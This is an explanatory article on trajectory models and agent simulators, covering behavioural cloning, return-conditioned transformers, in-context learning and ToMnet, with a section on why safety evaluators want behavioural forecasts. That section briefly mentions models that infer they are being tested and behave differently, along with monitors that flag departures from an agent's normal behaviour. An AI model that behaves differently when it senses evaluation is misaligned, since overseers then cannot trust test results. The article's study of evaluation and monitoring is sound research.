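# Trajectory models and agent simulators: predicting what a learned agent will do from what it has done

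## What are trajectory models and agent simulators?

A trajectory model is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that learns from records of what an agent observed and did, and predicts how such a record will continue. Most often it predicts the agent's next action. An agent simulator is a trajectory model run repeatedly in place of the agent. Each predicted action is added to the record as if the agent had taken it, the environment responds, and the model predicts the next action, which eventually produces a whole run of behaviour. The agent being simulated, called the target agent, can be a game-playing program, a robot controller, a self-driving car, or a language model with access to a command line.

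Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the subject, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state of the world, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, changes in response and may also change on its own. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. A policy can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same situation, or stochastic, giving each available action a probability. The environment also returns a reward, a number that rates how things are going, and training pushes the agent towards policies that collect more reward over time. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with alternating observations and actions, plus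 the rewards if they were logged. Researchers also call a run a rollout, especially when they generate it deliberately by running an agent or a simulator step by step.

Language-model agents leave such records during ordinary work. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes how the frameworks that run software-engineering agents log a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. An action might be a file edit or a shell command, and the observation is the edit confirmation or the command's output. The record need not include the agent's written reasoning. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) keep only the task, the observations and the actions. They also treat the agent as a language model plus its harness, the software that manages the model's history, tools and planning. By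 that definition, the same language model in a new harness is a different agent, and records from the old harness may be a poor guide to what it will do.

### An agent at a junction

Suppose an agent in a maze repeatedly reaches a junction with a coloured sign. In a log of 50 visits, the sign was always green, and the agent turned left 45 times and right 5 times. The simplest trajectory model is a frequency table, which gives a left turn at a green sign a probability of 45/50, or 0.9. That is a decent forecast, and we can estimate its uncertainty from the same log. If the visits are independent and the agent is not changing, a standard 95% interval for the true rate of left turns runs from about 79% to 96%, and more visits would narrow it.

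Now the sign turns blue. The log contains no visits with a blue sign, and a million more green visits would not show what the agent does at blue. An agent that turns left 90% of the time whatever the colour would have produced this log with exactly the same probability as one that turns left 90% of the time at green and always turns right at blue. Any method that ranks candidate models by how well they fit the log therefore ranks models of these two agents equally.

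A neural network trained on the log will still output a prediction for blue, perhaps a confident one, because a network produces an output for any input of the right shape. The prediction depends on how the network encodes colour and what it generalises from green, not on anything the agent did at a blue sign. Situations that the training trajectories do not cover, or cover too rarely to learn from, are usually called "out of distribution".

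No long history ever repeats exactly, so every forecast about a real agent is out of distribution in some strict sense, and a trajectory model must always treat some different situations as alike. It is probably harmless to treat a green sign at noon like a green sign at dusk. But treating a blue sign like a green one requires a guess about which features of the scene the agent responds to, and that guess can't be checked against the log.

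### The agent, the world, and the agent in a simulated world

The probability of a whole trajectory splits into two kinds of factor. Written out in the form that OpenAI gives, with s for states, a for actions and π for the policy, it is

P(trajectory) = P(s_0) × π(a_0 | s_0) × P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × …

The π factors describe the agent, and all the others describe the world. A network that learns the π factors is a model of the agent, while one that learns how states follow from earlier states and actions is a world model. The two are easy to confuse because both can be trained on the same logs and both predict what comes next.

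In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Gato on the logged behaviour of many specialist agents. Gato is a model of the agent rather than of the world, because its training objective counts errors on text and logged actions but ignores errors on images and other observations. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a world model, a simulator built from recorded interactions that takes the history so far and an action supplied from outside, then generates the next observation. At the junction, a model of the agent predicts a 90% chance of turning left, while a world model predicts what the agent would see after turning left.

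People sometimes say they are simulating an agent when they run the real agent in an artificial setting, without any model of the agent. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran trained agents inside learned world models and used the rollouts to help predict what the agents would do next in the real environment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models at OpenAI. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, kept the opening of each, and had a candidate model write the next reply.

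When a forecast goes wrong, the likely source of the error depends on what was simulated. If the real agent runs in an artificial world, its policy is exact, so any error apart from chance comes from the world. If an agent simulator runs in the real environment, the error comes from the simulated policy. Running an agent simulator in a learned world risks both kinds of error. Access to the real agent doesn't automatically solve the problem of the blue sign. A tester can show the agent a mock-up and watch what it does, which isn't possible with the log alone, but a world model learned from the same green-only log has no blue signs in its training data either.

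In driving research, confusingly, "trajectory prediction" means forecasting where cars and other road users will go, given their motion so far and the scene around them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes such a predictor as a passive observer. It does not act, so its errors do not compound from step to step as an acting model's do. Predictors that treat each vehicle separately can also produce paths that collide with one another. To become an agent simulator, such a model would have to control a car in traffic that reacts to it.

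### The prediction problem

Chung and colleagues give the task a formal statement. Fix the agent's policy. Let H_t stand for the state S_t, action A_t and reward R_t at step t, and let H_{t:T} be the trajectory from step t to the last step, T. Then choose a function f that picks out of that trajectory whatever the forecaster cares about. The problem is to estimate

P( f(H_{t:T}) | S_t, A_t ),

the distribution of f given the present state and action. Almost everything depends on the choice of f. It could return the total reward still to come, or the agent's final position, or simply whether the run succeeds. *Divergent Paths* (2026) is about a question of that last type: how much of the outcome of a language-model agent's run one can recover from its actions and observations alone.

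Chung and colleagues concentrate on two choices of f. For action prediction, f returns the next L actions, and the target becomes

P( A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+L} | S_t, A_t ).

This is a joint distribution over sequences, which contains more information than L separate forecasts. Suppose an agent turns either left twice or right twice, with equal probability. Each turn on its own has a 50% chance of being left. A forecaster who reported only that, and treated the turns as independent, would give "left, then right" a 25% chance, even though it never happens.

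For event prediction, the forecaster defines an indicator g that equals 1 whenever the event of interest occurs, and estimates the chance that it occurs at least once within L steps:

P( g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 for some k from 1 to L | S_t, A_t ).

Chung and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a self-driving car will run a red light within the next minute. Reinforcement learning has a related quantity, the generalised value function, which sums the expected occurrences of an event over all future steps, discounting later ones. Chung and colleagues point out that this sum can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability, and they find it harder to interpret than the probability that the event happens within the horizon.

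A forecaster who knows the agent's policy still has to predict which states the agent will reach, because the policy only specifies how it acts in each state. Suppose the agent at the junction turns left 90% of the time at green and 20% of the time at blue, and the forecaster knows this exactly. If 70% of the signs ahead are green and the rest blue, the chance of a left turn at the next one is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If all of them are green, it is 0.9. With a perfect model of the world, the forecaster could compute the exact distribution from the agent and the model, but Chung and colleagues consider this impractical in most settings. They instead treat forecasting as ordinary supervised learning, in which a predictor takes the current state and action from a log and learns to predict what came next.

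Their formula conditions on the state, a complete description of the world at that moment. Forecasters of language-model agents rarely have such a description, so Fujikawa and colleagues condition each action on the history so far, which consists of the task, the observations and the past actions. The junction agent may have read an instruction three rooms earlier, and a forecaster who looks only at the sign would miss it.

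### Where the names come from

Joseph Bloom (2023) first paired the two names in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, one of a series of posts on the inner workings of decision transformers. These networks choose actions based on the record so far and a requested amount of future reward. Bloom uses "trajectory model" as an existing label for models of this type, which learn from recorded runs to produce actions like those in the recordings. In a follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) explain that these models are appealing to study because they are smaller and simpler than language models, yet the recorded trajectories play much the same role as training text, and the requested reward works a lot like an instruction.

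Bloom's term "agent simulator" extends an idea from "Simulators", an essay about language models by Janus. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains that GPT simulates how texts play out under the rules and genres of language, much as physics simulates how events play out under physical law. The same model will give cleverer answers when completing a text about a very clever machine than when completing one about an ordinary question. Bloom applied this idea to Gato, which its makers had called a generalist agent. Bloom replied that "Gato is not an agent. Not unless GPT4 is", and renamed it a generalist agent simulator.

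This is partly a disagreement about words, since by the textbook definition anything that takes in observations and picks actions is an agent, including Gato, which plays Atari games. But if we call a network an agent simulator, we should judge it by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the target agent's, mistakes included, rather than by how well it does the task, as we would judge an agent. Suppose the exit of a maze lies to the left of a junction, and the target agent turns right one time in ten. A network that always turns left is excellent at running the maze but is a slightly inaccurate simulator of that agent.

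The qualifier "agent" matters because such a model may simulate only the agent, without its environment. Bloom notes that the decision transformer's designers first meant it to predict states and rewards as well as actions, which would have made it a full simulator. The version he studied predicts only actions, so something else has to supply the environment.

### What the forecaster has access to

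Some forecasters have only records of an agent's past behaviour. They can count, fit a neural network, or look for other structure in the records. *ATLAS* (2026), for instance, takes the trajectories of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses and models their behaviour as automata, which are maps of discrete states and the transitions between them. Records are often the easiest evidence to get, but they don't let the forecaster settle the case of the blue sign.

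Others can run the agent in a situation and watch what it does, or at least score it. Scoring means giving the agent a recorded history and reading off the probability it assigns to the next recorded action, which doesn't require running the environment. Fujikawa and colleagues scored 100 open-weight language models this way on 500 trajectories (10,388 steps) that just two of the models had generated in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. They then predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from its pattern of scores and the measured results of the other 99 models. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. But on MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks, model size alone predicted success better than the scores did (0.64 against 0.56).

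This comparison needs no world model, because two agents scored on the same trajectory share the same environment factors, which cancel. However, the scored histories come from other agents, and the agent being scored may never reach them on its own. Fujikawa and colleagues tested how much this matters by running eight models and directly measuring how far their distributions of trajectories diverged. Distances computed from scores put the 28 pairs of models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but overstated the gaps by a median factor of 7.5. Scoring therefore looks reliable for identifying which agents resemble each other, but much less reliable for measuring how much they differ.

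The forecasters with the most access can read the agent's internal computations. Chung and colleagues define the inner state as everything the agent computes on the way to its action. In an agent that plans explicitly, this includes the sequences of moves it considered before choosing. In a plain neural network, it is the activity of the hidden layers, which may or may not contain anything like a plan.

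Auditors of AI systems use names for levels of access that do not exactly match these. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or activations, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights. Running an agent therefore requires black-box access, scoring requires limited grey-box access, and reading internal computations lies somewhere between grey-box and white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an audit should require, in part because it lets the auditor inspect a system prospectively. Records alone, such as a log of green signs, fall below this minimum and do not allow such inspection, because the forecaster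 cannot choose the inputs.

### Why a safety evaluator would want forecasts

Evaluators have to judge a system before it does damage, but their tests are an imperfect guide to what it will do in use. Williams and colleagues list three weaknesses of the usual pre-release tests: they may cover too few of the ways people will use the model, they draw on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. People deciding whether to release a model also need to know how often a known misbehaviour will occur in ordinary use, which they cannot measure directly from deliberately hard cases. After release, a forecast can give someone time to intervene, as when a passenger or supervisor learns a few seconds ahead that the car is likely to run a red light. *ATLAS* proposes a related use, in which a learned model of normal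 behaviour runs alongside the agent and flags departures from it. Evaluators outside the AI companies are at a disadvantage because the best records of real use are private conversations, which the companies usually cannot share, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

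## How does a sequence model learn to reproduce an agent?

A sequence model takes a series of items and assigns a probability to each possible next item, as a language model does with text. To make one reproduce an agent, researchers write the agent's trajectories as such series, train the model to predict the actions in them, and then have it act by sampling from its predictions. The main designs date from 2021 and 2022 and differ mostly in the input the model receives and the parts of the trajectory it has to predict.

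### From a log to a series of tokens

The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It reads tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. A language-model agent's log is already text, so it needs little conversion, but a robot's log is a table of numbers, and someone has to decide how to divide it into tokens.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) describes the Trajectory Transformer, which turns every number in the log into its own token by sorting it into a bin. A step with N state numbers, M action numbers and one reward takes N + M + 1 tokens. A simulated robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motor commands uses 24 tokens per step, or 24,000 for a run of 1,000 steps.

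The choice of bins limits what the model can reproduce. Janner and colleagues tried bins of equal width and bins that each hold an equal share of the data, which performed similarly on most tasks. But in one dataset from a running robot, the speeds varied so widely that equal-width bins could not capture the expert's precise motor commands. The robot scored 41 with equal-width bins and 95 with equal-share bins, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

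*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned layer instead of bins. The layer turns each state into a single token, however many numbers the state contains, so a step takes only three tokens: one for the state, one for the action and one for a reward signal, explained below. In most Atari games, the model's input covered the last 30 steps. Gato, the generalist network of Reed and colleagues, mixes data from the most sources. It puts data from 604 tasks into the same flat format and handles all of them with one set of weights.

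### Training on the next action

The simplest way to train such a model is behavioural cloning. Write h_t for the history up to step t, including the current observation but not the action that followed it. The model π_θ, with adjustable weights θ, gets the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_runs Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

and training adjusts θ to make this as small as possible. In words, the model pays a penalty at each step that grows as the probability it gave to the agent's actual action shrinks.

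The junction log has 45 left turns and 5 right turns at a green sign. A model that gives left a probability of 0.9 has a total loss of 16.3. At 0.5 the loss is 34.7, and at 0.99 it is 23.5, because the model then gives each of the five right turns a probability of only 0.01. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.9, the share of left turns in the log. Behavioural cloning therefore trains a model to reproduce the agent's lapses at the right rate, as a simulator should.

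This only works if the model outputs probabilities. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Chen and colleagues instead minimised the squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the average action. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average action is to drive straight into it. The Trajectory Transformer's bins avoid this because the model can put half the probability on each side.

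To produce a rollout, we run the trained model forward and draw each action at random from the predicted probabilities. If we always took the most likely action, an agent that turns left 90% of the time would always turn left in the rollout. Errors can accumulate because a rollout's history contains the model's own earlier actions, while the training histories all come from the real agent.

The same loss applies to language-model agents. An action is then a string of tokens w_1, …, w_n, such as a shell command, and its log-probability is a sum over those tokens:

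log π_θ(a_t | h_t) = Σ_j log p_θ(w_j | h_t, w_1, …, w_{j−1}).

Developers who fine-tune a language model on another agent's recorded runs generally use this sum and leave out tokens from tools or web pages, since those belong to the environment. Fujikawa and colleagues used the same kind of probability to compute scores for 100 open-weight models, but no training was needed because the models could already process the logs.

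### Asking for a return

Logs often mix good and bad runs, and plain behavioural cloning copies the mixture. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer adds an input that lets the user choose between them. The return-to-go at step t is the total reward still to come,

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T,

which anyone can compute afterwards for a finished run. The model learns to predict

P(a_t | G_t, s_t, earlier returns-to-go, states and actions).

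At run time nobody knows the true return-to-go, so the user supplies a target. Each reward is subtracted from the target until the run ends, so if the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next input is 7. MemoryDT, the small network whose internals Bloom and Bailey analysed, is a model of this type. If we remove G_t from the input, the method becomes behavioural cloning.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the return input does anything beyond selecting the best runs by comparing the Decision Transformer with behavioural cloning on only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, the two performed about equally, averaging 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning. On Atari, with just 1% of the available log, the Decision Transformer scored much higher. In Breakout it scored 267.5, against 28.5 for cloning on the best tenth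 and 138.9 for cloning on all the data. When data is scarce, the model evidently still learns something about the game from the bad runs.

In a puzzle called Key-to-Door, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third, and it gets a reward only at the end. Chen and colleagues trained models on 1,000 runs of random actions, which solve the puzzle 3.1% of the time. The Decision Transformer solved it 71.8% of the time when given success as its target, while plain behavioural cloning solved it 1.4% of the time. Although the Decision Transformer is far better at solving the puzzle, the cloned model is a much closer simulation of the random agent that produced the training data.

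### When the high return was luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.9. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. In a log of 1,000 runs, the agent picked each action half the time. The log therefore contains 500 safe runs with a return of 0.9, about 50 gambles with a return of 1, and about 450 gambles with a return of 0.

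A return-conditioned model conditioned on a return of 1 gambles every time, because every logged run with that return was a gamble. It averages 0.1 when it could have had 0.9. More data does not help, since a log of a billion runs would have the same proportions.

This is a case of an example in Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, who also give the general formula. Let β be the policy that produced the log. With unlimited data, a model asked for return g learns

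P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The model multiplies the probability that the agent took each action by how often that action led to the return g, then divides by how often g occurred overall. For the gamble, this gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The formula doesn't distinguish between returns that the agent earned through its choices and returns that it got by chance.

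In this example the user could fix the problem by asking for a return of 0.9, but that isn't always possible. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a run can only return 0 or 1. With the same 0.1, the agent takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad action 90% of the time. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad action with probability 0.1. Half the runs that returned 1 therefore used the good action and half used the bad one. A model asked for 1 splits evenly between the two actions and averages 0.5, which is above the logged agent's 0.18 but well below the 0.9 it would average by always taking the good action. Asking for 0 would give a lower average than asking for 1.

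Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the shortfall between the requested return and the average result is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the largest chance that the world departs from its usual response to an action, α is the share of logged runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. (The target also has to fall by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.) In a fully deterministic world ε is 0, and the guarantee is perfect given unlimited data. For the gamble, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the bound is 2.2. That is no guarantee at all when returns lie between 0 and 1. Determinism doesn't solve everything either. They also construct a deterministic problem where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the run, because complete runs with a high return are so rare.

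Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same flaw independently and showed it in trained models. They point out that it had not shown up on the standard benchmarks because Atari games and simulated robots are nearly deterministic. They built three tasks with real randomness, each with a best possible average score of 1. The Decision Transformer scored −0.02 on a gambling task, 0.8 on Connect Four against a random opponent, and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048.

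Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the logged runs into clusters so that knowing a run's cluster does not help predict how the world will respond. It then replaces each run's return with its cluster's average. In the example above, one cluster would hold all the gambles, lucky or not, and average 0.1, while the other would hold the safe runs and average 0.9. A request for 0.9 then produces the safe action. ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81 on the three tasks. Researchers were still looking for fixes with guarantees three years later, as the title of *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) suggests.

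All this is a problem for people who want good decisions, but for someone simulating the agent, the formula correctly describes what the agent did in the runs that ended with a given return. A forecaster doesn't yet know what the return will be, but can draw it from its actual distribution instead of choosing it. In the example, returns of 1, 0 and 0.9 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. The model gambles for the first two and plays safe for the third, so it gambles with probability 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, as the agent did. A user who chooses a high target return instead gets a simulated agent that is luckier than the real one, and possibly more reckless.

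### Predicting the world as well

The Decision Transformer predicts only actions. The Trajectory Transformer's training objective sums the log-probabilities of states, actions and rewards, so the same network models the agent and its environment and can generate a whole rollout without the real environment.

Janner and colleagues trained a transformer on runs of a simulated humanoid, and it generated 100 steps of movement that looked the same as the humanoid's real movement. A conventional model of the robot's physics, which they tuned for comparison, was accurate for no more than a few dozen steps. A version of the transformer that could see only one step back did about as well as the full one, so long memory doesn't seem to explain the result. Memory started to matter when they hid half of the sensor readings at random. They also noticed that in some of the network's layers, predicted actions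 depended more on earlier actions than on earlier states. Relying on earlier actions makes sense for a robot that moves smoothly but could work badly for an agent that has to react to a sign.

To choose actions, Janner and colleagues used beam search, which extends many partial sequences at once and keeps the best ones. Keeping those with the highest predicted reward gives a planner, while keeping the most probable ones gives an imitator. The imitator scored 104% and 109% of the expert's level on two robot tasks. These results come from only 15 runs each, but they suggest that the imitator may not reproduce the expert faithfully, because a search for the most probable sequence tends to remove the agent's rarer choices, including its mistakes.

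It is unclear whether learning to predict the world makes a model better at predicting the agent. Chen and colleagues did not find it necessary, but *RoboCat* (2023), a robot-arm system that builds on Gato, performed better when it was also trained to predict future images. RoboCat used a different image encoder from Gato's, so the benefit may depend on how a model turns images into tokens.

*Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise and colleagues, 2022) treats behavioural cloning, return conditioning and world modelling as one task, in which a model predicts hidden parts of a trajectory from the rest. Hiding the latest action gives behavioural cloning. Showing the return-to-go as well gives return conditioning, and hiding the next state gives a world model. The UniMASK model trains on random combinations of hidden parts. A ten-step sequence allows about two million combinations, so training rarely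 includes the exact one a user later requests.

This is useful for forecasting because it lets us predict where the agent will be in three steps without simulating the steps in between. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, UniMASK's predicted positions matched the agent's usual routes. It could also infer a likely history from a final position. Random masking outperformed specialised training on half of the tasks Carroll and colleagues tried there. After extra training on each task, it did better on all of them except behavioural cloning. The broad training therefore brought no gain for plain next-action prediction, at least in this small setting.

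### One model, many agents

Logs often come from several agents and may not be labeled by agent. Suppose two agents are equally likely to have produced a log. At a green sign, the first turns left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. With no earlier turns in the log, the best prediction for the probability of a left turn is the average, 0.6.

Then the agent turns left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the first agent rises to

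0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The next left turn then has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. (This matches the probability of the first agent only by coincidence.) After a second left turn, the probability of the first agent rises to 0.9 and the prediction rises to 0.84. If the first turn had been to the right, the prediction would have fallen to 0.375.

In general, if agent i has policy π_i and prior probability p_i, the best prediction is

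P(a_t | h_t) = Σ_i P(i | h_t) × π_i(a_t | h_t),

where P(i | h_t) is proportional to p_i times the probability that agent i would have taken all the actions recorded so far. The world's responses cancel here too. Nobody has to program this into a sequence model. The formula gives the lowest possible average loss on the mixed log, so training pushes the model towards it.

The same thing happens during a rollout. The model draws its own first turn and then treats it as evidence about which agent it is simulating. If that turn is left, the model becomes more likely to turn left again. It gradually settles into one of the two agents, and chance determines which. The probabilities are still correct across many rollouts. Two left turns in a row have probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is the average of 0.81 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second. But any single rollout may simulate the wrong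 agent, so if we want a particular one, we have to begin with enough of its record to identify it.

A model learns to use such evidence only if its training sequences contain some. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained two transformers on expert runs through the rooms of a dungeon game. Each training sequence contained a single run for one transformer and several runs of the same level for the other. Both then received one demonstration of a labyrinth that was not in the training data. The transformer trained with several runs per sequence scored 0.78 in the labyrinth, and the other scored −0.32. With only one run per sequence, the second transformer never had an earlier run to help it predict a later one, so it had not learned to use the demonstration.

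### Language models as models of agents

Internet text is also a mixed log, with millions of authors and few labels. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model has to infer something about the writer to predict the next word.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. The articles it generated contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent, with 31% fitting an A author and 33% a B author. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set that activity to its average for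 A articles, 89% of the network's output was A-type.

So the network represents which author it is following and uses that to choose what comes next, but it doesn't hold the beliefs of any author. Andreas finds a similar pattern in earlier research on Amazon reviews, where one unit in a language model tracked whether a review was positive. The unit predicted star ratings with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of new reviews. He adds that real models do this much less cleanly than the toy network. His opening example is a GPT-3 text in which the narrator says both that she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and that her mother always made it for her.

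*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by Janus, argues that it is still too narrow to picture the model as a mixture of agents from which the prompt selects. Most useful prompts appear nowhere in the training text. They describe new people in new situations, and the model can continue them because language builds new meanings from familiar parts. Each generated word is also added to the prompt, so the "selected" agent keeps changing. The essay therefore distinguishes the simulator, which is analogous to the laws of physics, from the simulacra, the characters and processes it produces. On this view, whether GPT knows a fact or wants something is usually a question about a particular simulacrum.

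The objection holds for a mixture with a fixed list of agents. It is weaker against Andreas's version, in which the hidden variables are beliefs and goals that can combine in ways no real author ever combined them. But, as with the blue sign, the training text doesn't settle how an agent with a new combination would behave. *Simulators* raises this problem too.

The essay also claims that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from. Its main example is the Decision Transformer, which it credits with state-of-the-art results from random trajectories. This conflates two of Chen and colleagues' findings. The model succeeded with random data in small puzzles like Key-to-Door, but its benchmark scores came from logs of partly or fully trained agents. It did improve on its source data in the puzzles, but it relied on the kind of conditioning that lucky outcomes can distort.

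### Agents that are still learning

So far each agent has had a fixed policy. An agent in training changes its policy, and a model that assumes otherwise will predict that a beginner never improves. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, modelled the learning itself. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks and saved each program's entire training history. They then trained a transformer on these histories with the behavioural cloning loss. Crucially, the history h_t now covered many attempts at the task. To predict an action halfway through training, the model has to work out how good the learner currently is and what it is about to improve.

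One test was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with a hidden goal. The agent knows its own position but finds out where the goal is only by reaching it. Placed in a room with a new goal, the trained transformer explored, found the goal, and went back to it more efficiently in later attempts. Its weights didn't change during the test, so it learned only from the history in its input. To do this well, it needed a history covering between two and four whole attempts.

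Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network only on runs by finished experts, and in most settings that version failed to explore or learn. The difference was clearest when they filled the history with runs by a half-trained agent. The expert-only network kept performing at roughly that agent's level, while the distilled one kept improving. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know whether the half-trained agent is still learning. If it has stopped, the expert-only network is the better simulator, and if it hasn't, the distilled one is.

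The distilled learner also improved in fewer steps than the programs it imitated, partly because those programs pooled the experience of many parallel copies. Each saved history followed only one copy but included improvements that came from the others' experience. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up by keeping only every tenth attempt in a history. The speed-up is useful if the goal is a fast learner, but a forecast based on it would have the original program reaching a given skill too early.

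Recent work has focused on handling long learning histories, which can run to millions of steps. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of its input length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, keep the transformer but add a second network that repeatedly compresses older history into a small, fixed number of tokens.

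Ma and colleagues also show why cutting off old history does damage. They derive the mixture formula again, with tasks in place of agents. An ideal distilled model infers the task from the history and then acts as the learner would on that task, so deleting the early steps removes evidence about the task. They tested this with a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner made 50 pulls, went through a stretch of meaningless steps, and then made 50 more. A model with a short window lost access to the first 50 pulls and started exploring again. A model with a window long enough for the whole history coped with 50 meaningless steps, the number in its training data, but did much worse with 100 or 200. The compressing model matched the original learner at both longer delays, although neither appeared in its training data.

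## How well can an unfamiliar agent be predicted from a few observations?

A sequence model trained on a log of several agents' behavior can identify which of them it is predicting. A new agent, such as another company's negotiating bot, may not be one of them, but it probably resembles some agents that the forecaster has records of, and a few observations may show which ones.

Suppose we have logs of 1,000 maze agents at both green and blue signs, and 950 of them ignore the colour. We then watch a new agent turn left at nine out of ten green signs. We can predict that it will probably turn left at a blue sign too. This prediction relies on the other 1,000 agents, since the new one has never encountered a blue sign. In Bayesian terms, the population supplies a prior, and our observations of the new agent update it to a posterior.

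In 1951 George W. Brown described fictitious play, a way of solving games in which each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. Later programs kept a list of possible opponent types and updated the probability of each type as the opponent acted. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, trace this work through automated negotiation, where programs infer the other side's preferences, and ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met. They object that these methods assume a known list of types or a population like the one in training. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early deep-learning methods also relied on restrictive assumptions, and many later ones need full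 access to the opponent's trajectory during play.

### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to learn the prior from examples. They named it ToMnet after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In each training round, ToMnet receives a few runs by an unlabelled agent and predicts what that agent does in a new maze. This is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about agents.

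ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns each past run into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarize the agent. The mental state net produces a second list from that summary and the current run so far. The prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the maze. It outputs the probability of each next action, the object the agent is likely to take, and the squares it is likely to visit. The parts are named for their intended roles, but the basic training doesn't force the second list to represent a mental state.

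The first test used random agents with five actions (up, down, left, right and stay). Each agent had fixed probabilities for the five, whatever its surroundings. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly a typical agent spreads its choices. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the best forecast that it will take that action next is

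P = (n + α) / (N + 5α).

In one "species", α was 0.01 and nearly every agent strongly favoured one action. In another, α was 3 and most agents mixed their actions. After a single left move, the best forecast of another left is 1.01/1.05, or 96%, for the first species and 4/16, or 25%, for the second. ToMnet's forecasts came close to the best forecast for whichever species it had trained on.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on both species at once. If the two are equally common, seeing an agent move left once doesn't help tell them apart, because agents of either species move left first with probability 20%. The best estimate of the probability that the agent will move left again is then the average for the two species, 61%. A second left move raises the probability that the agent belongs to the near-deterministic species to 79%, while a different second move lowers it to 5%.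 ToMnet learned to make inferences about the species and the individual together.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested ToMnet on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions for 120 others. Without any labels, it inferred each agent's type from past runs and used it to predict, for example, that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall. It also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anti-clockwise.

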